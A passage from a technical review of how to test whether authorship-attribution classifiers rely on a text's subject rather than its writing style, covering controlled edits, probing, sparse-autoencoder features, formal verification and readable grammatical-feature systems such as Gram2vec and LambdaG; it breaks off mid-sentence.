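| Grammatical sequences and counts of style features | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 59% |
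| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| A separate BERT model for each writer | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 83% |
| One BERT model, only its last layer trained | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 70% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

The errors of the system based on grammar and style counts were spread almost as they would be if subject had no effect. The separate BERT models were strongly biased towards the wrong group. The single BERT model made the most errors of that kind, but it was also weak overall, with only about ten articles per writer to learn from.

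An ordinary cross-topic test would have missed much of this. One version of the separate BERT models and a system that used only grammatical sequences both scored 71 per cent on such a test. After the swap, the BERT models attributed 40 per cent of articles to someone in the wrong group, compared with 17 per cent for the grammatical system.

### Taking out the content, or the style

Another approach is to remove one kind of information and see how much performance drops. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes experiments in both directions with an embedding model trained to find texts by the same author. The measure of performance is mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across searches. A search scores 1 if the right text comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

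The researchers hid the words most likely to reveal the subject, up to nearly half of the words in the training texts, and then tested the model on complete texts. In one version, performance on Reddit fell only from 0.360 to 0.345, which suggests that a model can learn to recognise authors with little help from subject words. Performance fell further on fan fiction, a smaller and less varied collection, from 0.434 to 0.306. But hiding the words produced a different model, so an analyst cannot conclude from these results whether the original model, which was trained on every word, ignored the subject.

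The test in the other direction used the original model on query texts that software had paraphrased, changing the wording but keeping roughly the same meaning. On Reddit, the model's performance fell from 0.263 to 0.026, while that of an embedding designed to represent meaning fell from 0.043 to 0.026. Most of the authorship model's performance on Reddit therefore depended on something that paraphrasing removes, probably style.

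On fan fiction, the authorship model's score fell from 0.325 to 0.139 after paraphrasing, and the meaning-based embedding scored higher than that on the paraphrased texts. Names of characters and places often survive a paraphrase, so the authorship model may have relied on them in this collection. A model that shows little dependence on content in one collection can show much more in another.

### Topics that leak into the test

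Many benchmarks try to prevent topic matching by using different topics for training and testing. This works only if the labels describe distinct topics. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, examined a widely used fan-fiction collection in which each story's topic label is the film, book or series that inspired it. Because *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie* have separate labels, a random split could put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

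Their remedy represents each topic by the average embedding of its texts and selects topics one at a time, favoring those least similar to the ones already selected. To test it, they built a deliberately bad verifier that was given only the less frequent words, which are mostly content words. This verifier should have failed if the new division had removed topic as a clue, but its AUC fell only from 0.961 to 0.950.

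The fall is statistically significant, but 0.95 is still excellent. Separating topics between training and test may not stop a verifier from relying on topic, because it can match two texts by the unusual content words they share even if their topic was absent from the training data. Content words also include a writer's favourite adjectives and verbs, so some of the 0.95 may legitimately reflect writing style.

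### Newer models

Recent systems still depend on topic, though often less than earlier ones. *GerAV* (2026), a German benchmark, finds that fine-tuned language models score 0.06 higher on F1 when the training and test texts come from the same domain, and attributes the gap to some reliance on content. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) builds a model of each author from many texts instead of comparing single documents. Performance drops on Reddit communities absent from the training data, and the paper acknowledges that the models may still partly encode topic.

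General language models complicate these tests further because they may know who works on what. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested this with 34 recent research papers on language processing. Given five keywords and asked for one early-career and one senior researcher on the topic, Claude Opus 5.5 named a co-author of the paper 12 per cent of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53 per cent of the time. It did better still with the full text, which the paper takes as a sign that the model also uses style. But an abstract already contains some of its authors' style, and the full text adds much more about their subject, so the comparison does not separate the effect of style from that of subject.

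*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) describes two main remedies. Developers can control the topic when choosing training pairs, as Wegmann and colleagues did, or remove topic words from the input. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) argues that a single network usually still mixes style with content, and trains a separate network for each. A buyer should test such a model like any other, because a design meant to separate style from content may fail to do so.

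### What 300 unchanged decisions show

Suppose an agency changes the subject in 300 pairs of forum posts and the classifier's decision never changes. The true rate of change may still be above zero. If it is *r*, the probability of seeing no change in 300 independent edits is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

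The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that such an edit changes less than about 1 per cent of decisions. A single change among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation requires the results of the edits to be independent. If the agency made ten edits to each of 30 pairs, and the ten edits to a pair tended to succeed or fail together, it would in effect have only 30 tests, and the bound would be about 9.5 per cent.

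The bound also covers only the pattern tested. An agency that gets clean results for 20 patterns, with 300 edits each, can claim a bound of 1 per cent for any one of them. To be 95 per cent confident about all 20 at once, it has to raise the bound to about 2 per cent.

Changing a feature can also affect a classifier's score without changing its decision. If the threshold is 0.80 and changing the subject of a text lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.82, the classifier still reports a match, although the subject contributed a good deal to the score. Testers should record scores as well as decisions, and include pairs with scores close to the threshold.

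### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit rarely changes only its target. When a text contained several patterns, UNMASK usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. A stricter test on CivilComments removed one pattern at a time, and interjections then no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

Any rewriting might also lower a classifier's confidence, particularly here, because the classifiers had been trained on the original texts. A suitable control would be to make edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place. Ravuru and Srivastava report no such control, but the same procedure hardly affected BERT on film reviews, which is some reassurance. In the forum case, the examiner could change "van" to "lorry" in some posts as a control.

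Edits can also remove too little. In one published example, the hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote this to say that they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation then returned "false" because its list contains neither word. A person would find the sentence as negative as before, and BERT may have reacted to "cannot" much as it did to "no". The rule checks only for listed words, so a "false" result doesn't show that the negation is gone.

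The language model that judges the edits, Qwen3-32B, also makes mistakes. On examples chosen because people disagree about them, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 80 per cent of the time. When a human reviewer checked 100 edits it had accepted, 94 had kept the correct label. Most of the other six had shifted slightly in meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely", so a change in the classifier's output may be correct in those cases.

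A reader can decide whether a premise still contradicts a hypothesis, but authorship tests have no comparable check because nobody can say with certainty whether a rewritten post still sounds like the subcontractor. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) cites researchers who found it difficult to change a text's style while preserving its content. Small substitutions are therefore safer than rewriting the whole text, although they test less.

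### Patterns that nobody proposed

Testing whether a classifier relies on invoices cannot reveal that it relies on apostrophes. UNMASK searches more widely by having GPT-4o suggest hundreds of patterns at little cost. On CivilComments, its rules covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, but missed the words for men and women. The ten single words most closely tied to the label were all insults, so they covered none of the groups.

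The search also finds only cues that a short rule can express. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the shortcuts it cannot find, and examiners worry most about topic. A rule can look for "invoice", "payment" and "owed", but a post can be about debt without using any of these words. When the researchers applied the search to examples of good and bad chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns survived in one category. They could not tell whether that category had no surface cues or had cues that their rules could not describe.

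### When the subject is evidence

Someone still has to judge which patterns a classifier should rely on. UNMASK's largest effect on CivilComments came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which it classed as spurious. Many people would say insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

The same problem arises in authorship. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person probably did not write both. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* adds that someone who discusses only a few subjects on a forum may be easy to recognise by them. If the threat mentioned a detail of the building contract that only the subcontractor knew, the investigator should consider it, but separately from a similarity score that is supposed to measure style, so that it is not counted twice.

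### Texts unlike those in the test

A test result for one kind of text may not hold for another. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the best model placed another text by the same writer in its top five for 84 per cent of searches among research papers, but only 9 per cent among media reviews. They suggest that embeddings may do well on research papers partly because these papers preserve how an author organises a topic. A model could therefore rely on subject matter in one genre but make little use of it in another.

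*When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) is a benchmark for such shifts, covering changes in genre and over time. For the forum classifier, 300 unchanged decisions on long, calm posts would be weak evidence of how it would treat a 25-word threat. In such a short text, "invoice" makes up a larger share of the words, and the classifier has less evidence of style to use. The agency would have to repeat the test on short, angry messages, preferably from people who are owed money.

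## Can internal inspection or formal proof rule out a spurious signal?

Testing a classifier on edited texts shows only how it responds to the edits someone thought to make. An agency that wants to rule out a spurious signal could instead look for it inside the network, or try to prove mathematically that no permitted change to a text alters the classifier's decision.

### Reading a property from the embedding

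A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from another network's internal numbers. An agency could test whether the forum classifier's embeddings contain information about a post's subject by labeling a few thousand posts as about debt or not, training a probe on most of their embeddings and testing it on the rest. If the probe does much better than guessing, the embeddings contain that information.

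Authorship embeddings probably contain information about topic. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* compared the distances between authors in one model's embeddings with differences in their topics and style. The distances correlated fairly strongly with differences in topic, though more strongly with style.

A probe needs labelled examples, which limits what it can detect. *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023) points out that researchers must either choose properties that software can label or pay for labelling by hand. Software can easily label posts that mention a sum of money, but not posts that sound resentful.

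A network may also contain information that plays no part in its decisions. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) compared authorship models that shared the same starting network, training data and training objective. One kind averages the numbers for all tokens into a single embedding, as in the forum example, while the others compare tokens, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, directly. Probes read average word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words equally well from all of them, and from a general-purpose model with no authorship training. The probe results did not reflect how differently the authorship models performed. Averaging found 12 per cent of the matching texts in its top 20 results, while comparing tokens found 49 per cent.

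Kulumba and colleagues then looked for the layer at which each model's choice of author is determined. While a model processed a text by different authors, they replaced one layer's numbers with those from a text by the right authors, and checked whether the model now ranked it correctly. This worked reliably from layer 10 with averaging, and from layer 15 or 16 with the other methods. The result is hard to interpret, because replacing all of the numbers at any layer should make the later layers produce exactly what they would for the other text. Even a clear result would not show whether the signal at that layer reflected style or subject.

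### Removing the property

A more direct test removes the property from the embedding and checks whether the output changes. If the probe reads the property along a direction *w* of length 1, the software replaces each embedding *h* with

*h̃* = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*.

Suppose the first number in an embedding shows whether a text is about debt. The threat has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one of the suspect's posts has (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.64. Setting the first number to zero in both lowers the similarity to 0, so all of it came from the shared subject.

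Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this approach to study how BERT predicts words. They repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction until no new probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Accuracy of probe | Always choosing the most common label | BERT's word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
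|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Parts of speech clearly mattered for prediction. The evidence that grammatical relations mattered is weaker than the drop to 7.1 per cent accuracy suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 available directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

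Later methods remove information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than the original procedure did, so the test gave no evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE did not have this problem.

Even perfect removal of this kind hides a property only from linear probes, which compute a weighted sum. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the newer methods, notes that in the worst case a network could store a property like an encrypted message that no practical method could decode. If a probe fails to find the subject in an embedding, the subject may still be there in another form.

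### Switching off features for gender

Probing requires someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder searches for properties without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of internal numbers *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *fₙvₙ*

Each direction *vᵢ* is called a feature, *fᵢ* is how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total activity, so most features are zero for any one token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), for example, turns a list of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

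Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier with a known bias. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

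Their method, SHIFT, estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This step identified 67 influential features. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and switched those off by setting them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

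| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50 per cent of the time, so SHIFT removed most of the dependence. For comparison, the researchers used gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching off those features gave the same overall accuracy, but only 62.9 per cent accuracy in the worst group. Human judgement therefore worked at least as well as labels for choosing which features to remove. When the researchers tried to judge the network's individual neurons in the same way, they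 could interpret almost none of them.

For each feature, the human judge saw passages of general text that activated it strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was switched off. The judge needed no gender labels or biographies of male nurses, but had to know that the classifier was meant to detect profession and be able to recognise language associated with women. Marks and colleagues, who had built the bias into the data, did the judging themselves, although the method does not require anyone to know the unwanted signal in advance.

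An authorship analyst would find it harder to decide which features to reject. A feature for words about unpaid debts would be easy to reject, but one for polite business English could reflect the writer's habits, the subject or both. The analyst also cannot inspect everything the network does. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the features missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the network's internal numbers, and the classifier could still use that variation.

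### Shortcuts in detectors of AI-written text

Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to find shortcuts in a task close to authorship, deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a single autoencoder feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human texts in a space. However, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations also responded most to punctuation, so the researchers could have found the shortcut without the autoencoder.

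In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of AI-written peer reviews. Every detector was almost perfect, which made them suspect that the data contained spurious cues. One influential feature, labelled as a double colon after a bold heading, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for an opening square bracket, was active in 22,541 reviews by a Llama model and 7 by people. Dugan and colleagues leave the person auditing the detector to decide whether such features are spurious, because odd formatting is reasonable evidence if a machine produces it wherever it writes.

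They also checked whether the labels described what the detectors used. They gave a language model one feature's label and had it rewrite texts to remove only that property. The effect of rewriting correlated with the feature's importance at 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only at 0.36 to 0.62 for a broad mixture of texts. This test combines inspection with the controlled edits described in the previous section, and without it a label is a guess about what the feature does.

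Kerrigan and colleagues used features to look for errors in a classifier of news stories. Their tool, SAEfarer, can list the features most common in a group of errors, such as technology stories that the classifier mistakes for business stories. Five doctoral students who study such methods tried it for half an hour each. They generally liked it, but some features had no clear meaning. A passage copied from the tool's examples sometimes failed to activate the feature it was supposed to illustrate, because the activation had also depended on the rest of the original text.

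### Labels that are too broad

Using features to rule out a spurious signal in a classifier requires accurate feature labels. Dugan and colleagues turned a sample of their labels into exact search patterns and compared the results with the features' real activity. About half the labels matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Their example is a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the available texts never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on the usual automatic check.

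A feature can also seem to track a concept but stay inactive for some examples because a different feature activates for them instead, as *DECODE* (2026) describes. An examiner might switch off a feature labelled "words about debt" without realising that "invoice" activates another one. One label can fit many features, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out, so a correct label does not identify which feature matters. The paper also cites a finding that labels for autoencoder features score about as well when the network has random parameters as when it has been trained.

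Developers cannot easily tell which autoencoder to trust, either. Chanin (2026) audited an automatic score based on SHIFT that measures how well switching off features removes a known bias (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). At one setting, the score fell as autoencoders received more training, which would imply that untrained ones are better. A person's judgement and a balanced test support Marks and colleagues' result, so the audit does not undermine it. But an agency should not treat a good automatic score as evidence that it could repeat their success.

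### Bounding every permitted substitution

Formal verification can prove, as inspection cannot, that no permitted change to a text alters the classifier's decision. The user specifies which changes are permitted, and software tries to find a proof that covers them all, because there are too many versions to test individually. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word in a film review to change to one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions.

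They instead calculated a range that must contain the output for every version, a method called interval bound propagation. For an invented example, let the score depend on one word in the threat, which the network represents by two numbers, *u* and *v*:

score = 0.68 + 0.6*u* − 0.5*v*

| Permitted word | *u* | *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| "bill" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
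| "payment" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

Across these words, *u* lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and *v* between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest *u* with the largest *v*, because *v* has a negative weight:

0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.71

The highest score is 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.93. If the threshold is 0.70, the software has proved that all three words produce a match. With a threshold of 0.75, all three words still match, but the proof fails because the lower bound of 0.71 comes from a combination of *u* and *v* that no permitted word has. With a threshold of 0.80, the decision does change, because "payment" scores 0.76.

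With only three words, calculating each score would be simpler. The method becomes useful when many words can change at once, because the software needs only one range for each number and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Jia and colleagues' software checked 1,000 reviews in five seconds. A search for harmful substitutions in the same reviews took over three hours, and such a search cannot prove that none exist.

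However, the ranges widen at each layer, so proofs rarely succeed unless developers train the network to keep them narrow. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a fairly simple type that examines short stretches of text, with and without this constraint. With ordinary training, the network classified 89 per cent of reviews correctly, but they could prove that it stayed correct under every permitted substitution for only 0.1 per cent. Training it to keep the ranges narrow raised the proven share to 74.2 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy to 81 per cent. An agency that wanted such a proof for its forum classifier would probably have to retrain it, and the proof would cover only the new version.

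### The smallest set of words that fixes a decision

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of proof into an explanation. The paper's software finds the smallest set of words that guarantees the decision, however the other words change within permitted limits. It generates a candidate set, and a verification program either proves that the set is sufficient or returns a change that alters the decision. The software then uses that change to generate a better set.

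This method can test for spurious words. The user names words that should not matter, such as the names of actors in a film review, and the software looks for a sufficient set without them. If none exists, some permitted change to those words alone would alter the decision. The researchers found such cases in reviews that mentioned Austin Powers and Salma Hayek. However, swapping in real words may not alter the decision, because the permitted changes include combinations of numbers that belong to no real word, as in the example above.

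The guarantee is much stronger than that of Anchors, a popular method that finds influential words by testing random changes. On tweets and short film reviews, the words Anchors chose preserved the decision in at least 97 per cent of its own random tests on average. But at most 12.5 per cent of these explanations passed La Malfa and colleagues' check of every permitted change, and for one network none did.

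The limits on how words can change matter a great deal. If words can change too freely, the smallest sufficient set is often the whole text, which explains nothing. If they can change only to close neighbours, the test may miss the signal the user cares about. The nearest neighbours of "invoice" are probably words such as "bill" and "payment", so a classifier that relies entirely on the subject of debt could still provably keep its match when those words are substituted.

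### Small networks and word-for-word changes

These proofs succeeded on networks far simpler than current language models. La Malfa and colleagues used small networks and texts of up to 100 words, and reported results for 40 representative texts. Jia and colleagues handled reviews hundreds of words long, but they used simple networks and asked a less demanding question. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also proved results for synonym substitutions and changed letters.

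Deeper networks need other methods. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were useless for BERT because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method, CISS, certified 76.45 per cent of film reviews and 90.58 per cent of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

Even a proof method that worked for networks of any size would prove only what the user had specified. To prove that the forum classifier ignores subject matter, someone would have to formally define which texts share the threat's style but concern something else. No agreed definition exists, and style may not be fully separable from subject.

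Chaining together lists of similar words does not solve the problem. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to similar words, and those to words similar to them, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included both "good" and "terrible". Their proofs also cover only word-for-word replacements, whereas a change of subject usually requires new sentences.

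## Can a classifier be built from features people can check?

Developers can build an authorship classifier from features that a person can find in the text, rather than inspect or prove things about a finished network that nobody designed to be understood. They can also combine such features with a neural network, or attach readable descriptions to a network afterwards.

### Counting grammar

Gram2vec represents a text as 680 numbers, each the frequency of a named feature. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) divides the features into nine groups.

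| Group | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 63 | capital *T* |
| Punctuation marks | 19 | question mark |
| Emojis | 10 | one particular emoji |
| Parts of speech | 18 | verb |
| Pairs of neighbouring parts of speech | 324 | adjective, then proper noun |
| Word forms | 46 | superlative in "-est" |
| Grammatical relations | 45 | subject of a passive verb |
| Sentence constructions | 10 | tag question |
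| Function words | 145 | "with" |

A program parses the text, counts the features and divides each count by the total for its group. To show which frequencies are unusual, it then converts each one to a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is a feature's frequency in this text, μ is its average in a set of reference texts and σ is its standard deviation in that set. If semicolons make up 4 per cent of the suspect's punctuation, and forum members average 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5, his z-score for semicolons is 2. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of z-scores.

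To trace a match, an analyst looks for features on which both texts depart from the average in the same direction, then finds where those features occur. In one collection of text messages, the highest score was 6.72, for a coordinating conjunction followed by a subordinating one. That score came from two phrases, "but why is that her name" and "But with all the fitting rooms closed". Two instances of a rare pattern can move a score this far when the text is short. A reader can easily find both phrases, but might object that "why" is usually an adverb and "with" a preposition. The count therefore depends on the parser's labels as well as on the text.

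Gram2vec is much less accurate than LUAR, a neural authorship model from 2021. On texts from several genres, Gram2vec had an equal error rate of 27.6 per cent and LUAR 15.5 per cent. A weighted combination of the two reached 15.1 per cent. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes how LUAR cuts a text into 16 equal segments, takes 32 tokens at random from each and combines the results into an embedding of 512 numbers, none of which has a name. Its developers trained it on comments by a million Reddit users.

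### Scoring grammatical sequences

Nini and colleagues propose another readable method, LambdaG, which scores sequences of words instead of separate counts. To hide the subject matter, a program first replaces most words with their part of speech, keeping only grammatical words and punctuation. "The cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N", and "invoice" becomes N, like any other noun.

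The software then uses the suspect's known posts to estimate how probable each token is after the tokens before it in the sentence, looking back at most nine. It builds up to 100 comparison models in the same way, each from a random sample of other people's sentences. The score of a token *t* in the disputed text is

λ(*t*) = (1/*r*) Σ log [*P*(*t* | context; suspect) / *P*(*t* | context; comparison model *j*)],

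where *r* is the number of comparison models and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the suspect's model gives "whilst" a probability of 0.02 at the start of a sentence, and two comparison models give it 0.002 and 0.005. The ratios are 10 and 4, their base-10 logarithms are 1 and 0.60, and "whilst" scores 0.80. The score of the whole text is the sum of its token scores.

A token scores highly only if the suspect is more likely than other people to use it in that context, so the score reflects how unusual a feature is. Each token's share of the total score is also exact, whereas an attribution method estimates each token's effect on the output of a separate network.

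An analyst can rank the sentences by score, colour the highest-scoring tokens and search the reference texts for the same sequence. In one restaurant review, the software marked "cant", without an apostrophe, in "so i cant". Only one other author in the collection combined "so", a pronoun and "cant". In a set of chat messages, it marked the ordinary-looking "she didn't". "She" occurred 417 times in the collection, but only two other authors wrote "she didn't", and neither began a sentence with it.

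The analyst still has to work out which construction the colours point to. Nini and colleagues recognised one, "get … to do what", only after further manual searching. Nobody could recompute the probabilities by hand, because the software blends counts from longer and shorter sequences and draws the comparison sentences at random. To reproduce the results, another examiner would need the same program, texts and samples.

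Accuracy also depends on the reference texts. It fell by 0.27 when the researchers analysed chat logs with academic papers as the reference, but only slightly when they used restaurant reviews as the reference for product reviews.

### Repeated evidence

LambdaG's total has the form of a log-likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did, so a base-10 logarithm of 4 means 10,000 times more probable. But many of LambdaG's raw scores lie between 50 and 100, and one reached 3,322. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, suggest the scores are inflated because the sum counts every repetition of a habit as new evidence.

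An impersonator could exploit this. Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife Debbie, had noticed that she liked semicolons and used even more of them than she did. In LambdaG's raw score, each copied semicolon could count as further evidence that Debbie was the author. Barlow and colleagues propose multiplying this score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the masked text. If 60 of 200 tokens occur only once, the score shrinks to 30 per cent of its original size. This correction did better in 45 per cent of tests than the usual one, which has to be fitted to many pairs of texts with known authors.

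### A comparison on twelve collections

Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on 12 collections. LambdaG was the most accurate on seven and came second on four. The table gives the AUC for five of the collections. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. LUAR appears twice, once with the full text and once with the content words hidden, as they are for LambdaG.

| Texts | LambdaG | LUAR, full text | LUAR, content words hidden |
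|---|---|---|---|
| Business emails | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Forum answers on different topics | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Short restaurant and hotel reviews | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| News articles | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The researchers arranged the forum answers so that matching by subject gives the wrong result. Each same-author pair has one text from a statistics community and one from a community about academic life, while both texts in a different-author pair come from the same community. LUAR did better on these pairs without the content words.

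On news articles, LUAR lost its large lead when the content words were hidden. Some of that lead may have come from the subject, since reporters tend to cover one field, although the hidden words may also include a reporter's favourite verbs. The comparison probably exaggerates LUAR's dependence on content, because its developers had trained it on ordinary text and Nini and colleagues had only 6,402 cases to adapt it with. In all 12 collections, LambdaG was between 0.5 and 8 percentage points more accurate with the content words hidden.

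A classifier built from readable features can still rely on spurious signals. A simple linear classifier that compares feature frequencies beat LambdaG on the forum answers, with an AUC of 0.98, but scored 0.51 on the restaurant and hotel reviews, about the same as guessing. Its training pairs were built in the same way as the test pairs, so it may have learned to treat a change of community as a sign of the same author.

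### A readable score with a neural correction

Residualized similarity, the system by Zeng and colleagues that combines grammatical counts with a neural network, starts from the Gram2vec score *s* for two texts. The correct answer *y* is 1 if one person wrote both and −1 if not. A neural network learns to predict the error in the readable score,

*r* = *y* − *s*,

and the system adds its prediction *r̂* to the score:

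final score = *s* + *r̂*

If Gram2vec gives a same-author pair a score of 0.4, the ideal correction is 0.6. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and the ideal correction. The table shows the AUC of each part and of the combination, with LUAR as the neural network.

| | Reddit | Amazon reviews | Fan fiction | Russian web comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2vec alone | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
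| LUAR alone | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Combined | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The combination comes close to LUAR while keeping a part that people can check. Zeng and colleagues then replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, another set of linguistic features. On Reddit, ELFEN scored 0.59 alone and 0.80 with a correction, the same combined score as with Gram2vec. They count this as a success because the method does not depend on one set of features. The result also suggests that the network makes up for whatever the readable features lack. If so, an analyst could get different readable reasons for the same match from two equally accurate systems.

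### What an interpretability confidence of 0.80 means

To show how much of a decision comes from the readable part, Zeng and colleagues define an interpretability confidence. For a same-author verdict it is

(1 + *s*) / (1 + *s* + |*r̂*|).

For a same-author verdict, the formula measures Gram2vec's contribution from −1, the lowest possible similarity, using 1 + *s*. For a different-author verdict, it measures from 1, the highest, using 1 − *s*.

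Suppose the threshold is 0.3. In one comparison, Gram2vec gives the threat and the suspect's posts a score of 0.4 and the network adds 0.35. The final score of 0.75 is a match, with a confidence of 1.4 / 1.75 = 0.80. In another comparison, Gram2vec gives −0.2 and the network adds 0.7. The final score of 0.5 is also a match, with a confidence of 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53, but only because of the network's addition, since the Gram2vec score alone is below the threshold.

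Because the confidence figure is measured from a starting point of −1, it can be high even when the readable features add nothing to the final score. If Gram2vec finds no similarity, with a score of 0, and the network adds 0.5, the confidence is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, although the whole final score came from the network. A user could easily misread 0.53 as meaning that readable features account for just over half of the case for a match. The average confidence on Reddit was 0.65, which Zeng and colleagues consider a useful degree of interpretability, but it does not show that the readable features contributed most of the score.

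The measure also doesn't show whether the verdict is right. Any decision with a correction of zero gets a confidence of 1, even if it is wrong. The measure doesn't show what the correction relied on either, which might be the invoices. A controlled edit could test this. If replacing the invoices with a damaged van leaves the Gram2vec score almost unchanged but cuts the correction from 0.7 to 0.2, the neural part was using the subject matter. An analyst would learn more from seeing *s*, *r̂* and the verdict without the correction than from the single ratio.

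### When the correction reverses the verdict

Zeng and colleagues argue that the readable features still help explain a reversed decision because they contributed to the final score. Their example is a pair of fan-fiction passages by one author, judged at a threshold of 0.5. Gram2vec gave 0.20, the network added 0.82, and the verdict changed from "different authors" to "same author", with a confidence of 0.59. The explanation lists features the passages share. Both often put a preposition directly before a punctuation mark, as in "up!", both use the passive voice, and neither contains a comma.

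These features are real, and they did raise the Gram2vec score. But they help to explain the 0.20, which was too low for a match, and leave the 0.82 unexplained. The way the system selects features makes this hard to notice. For a same-author verdict, it ranks each feature by

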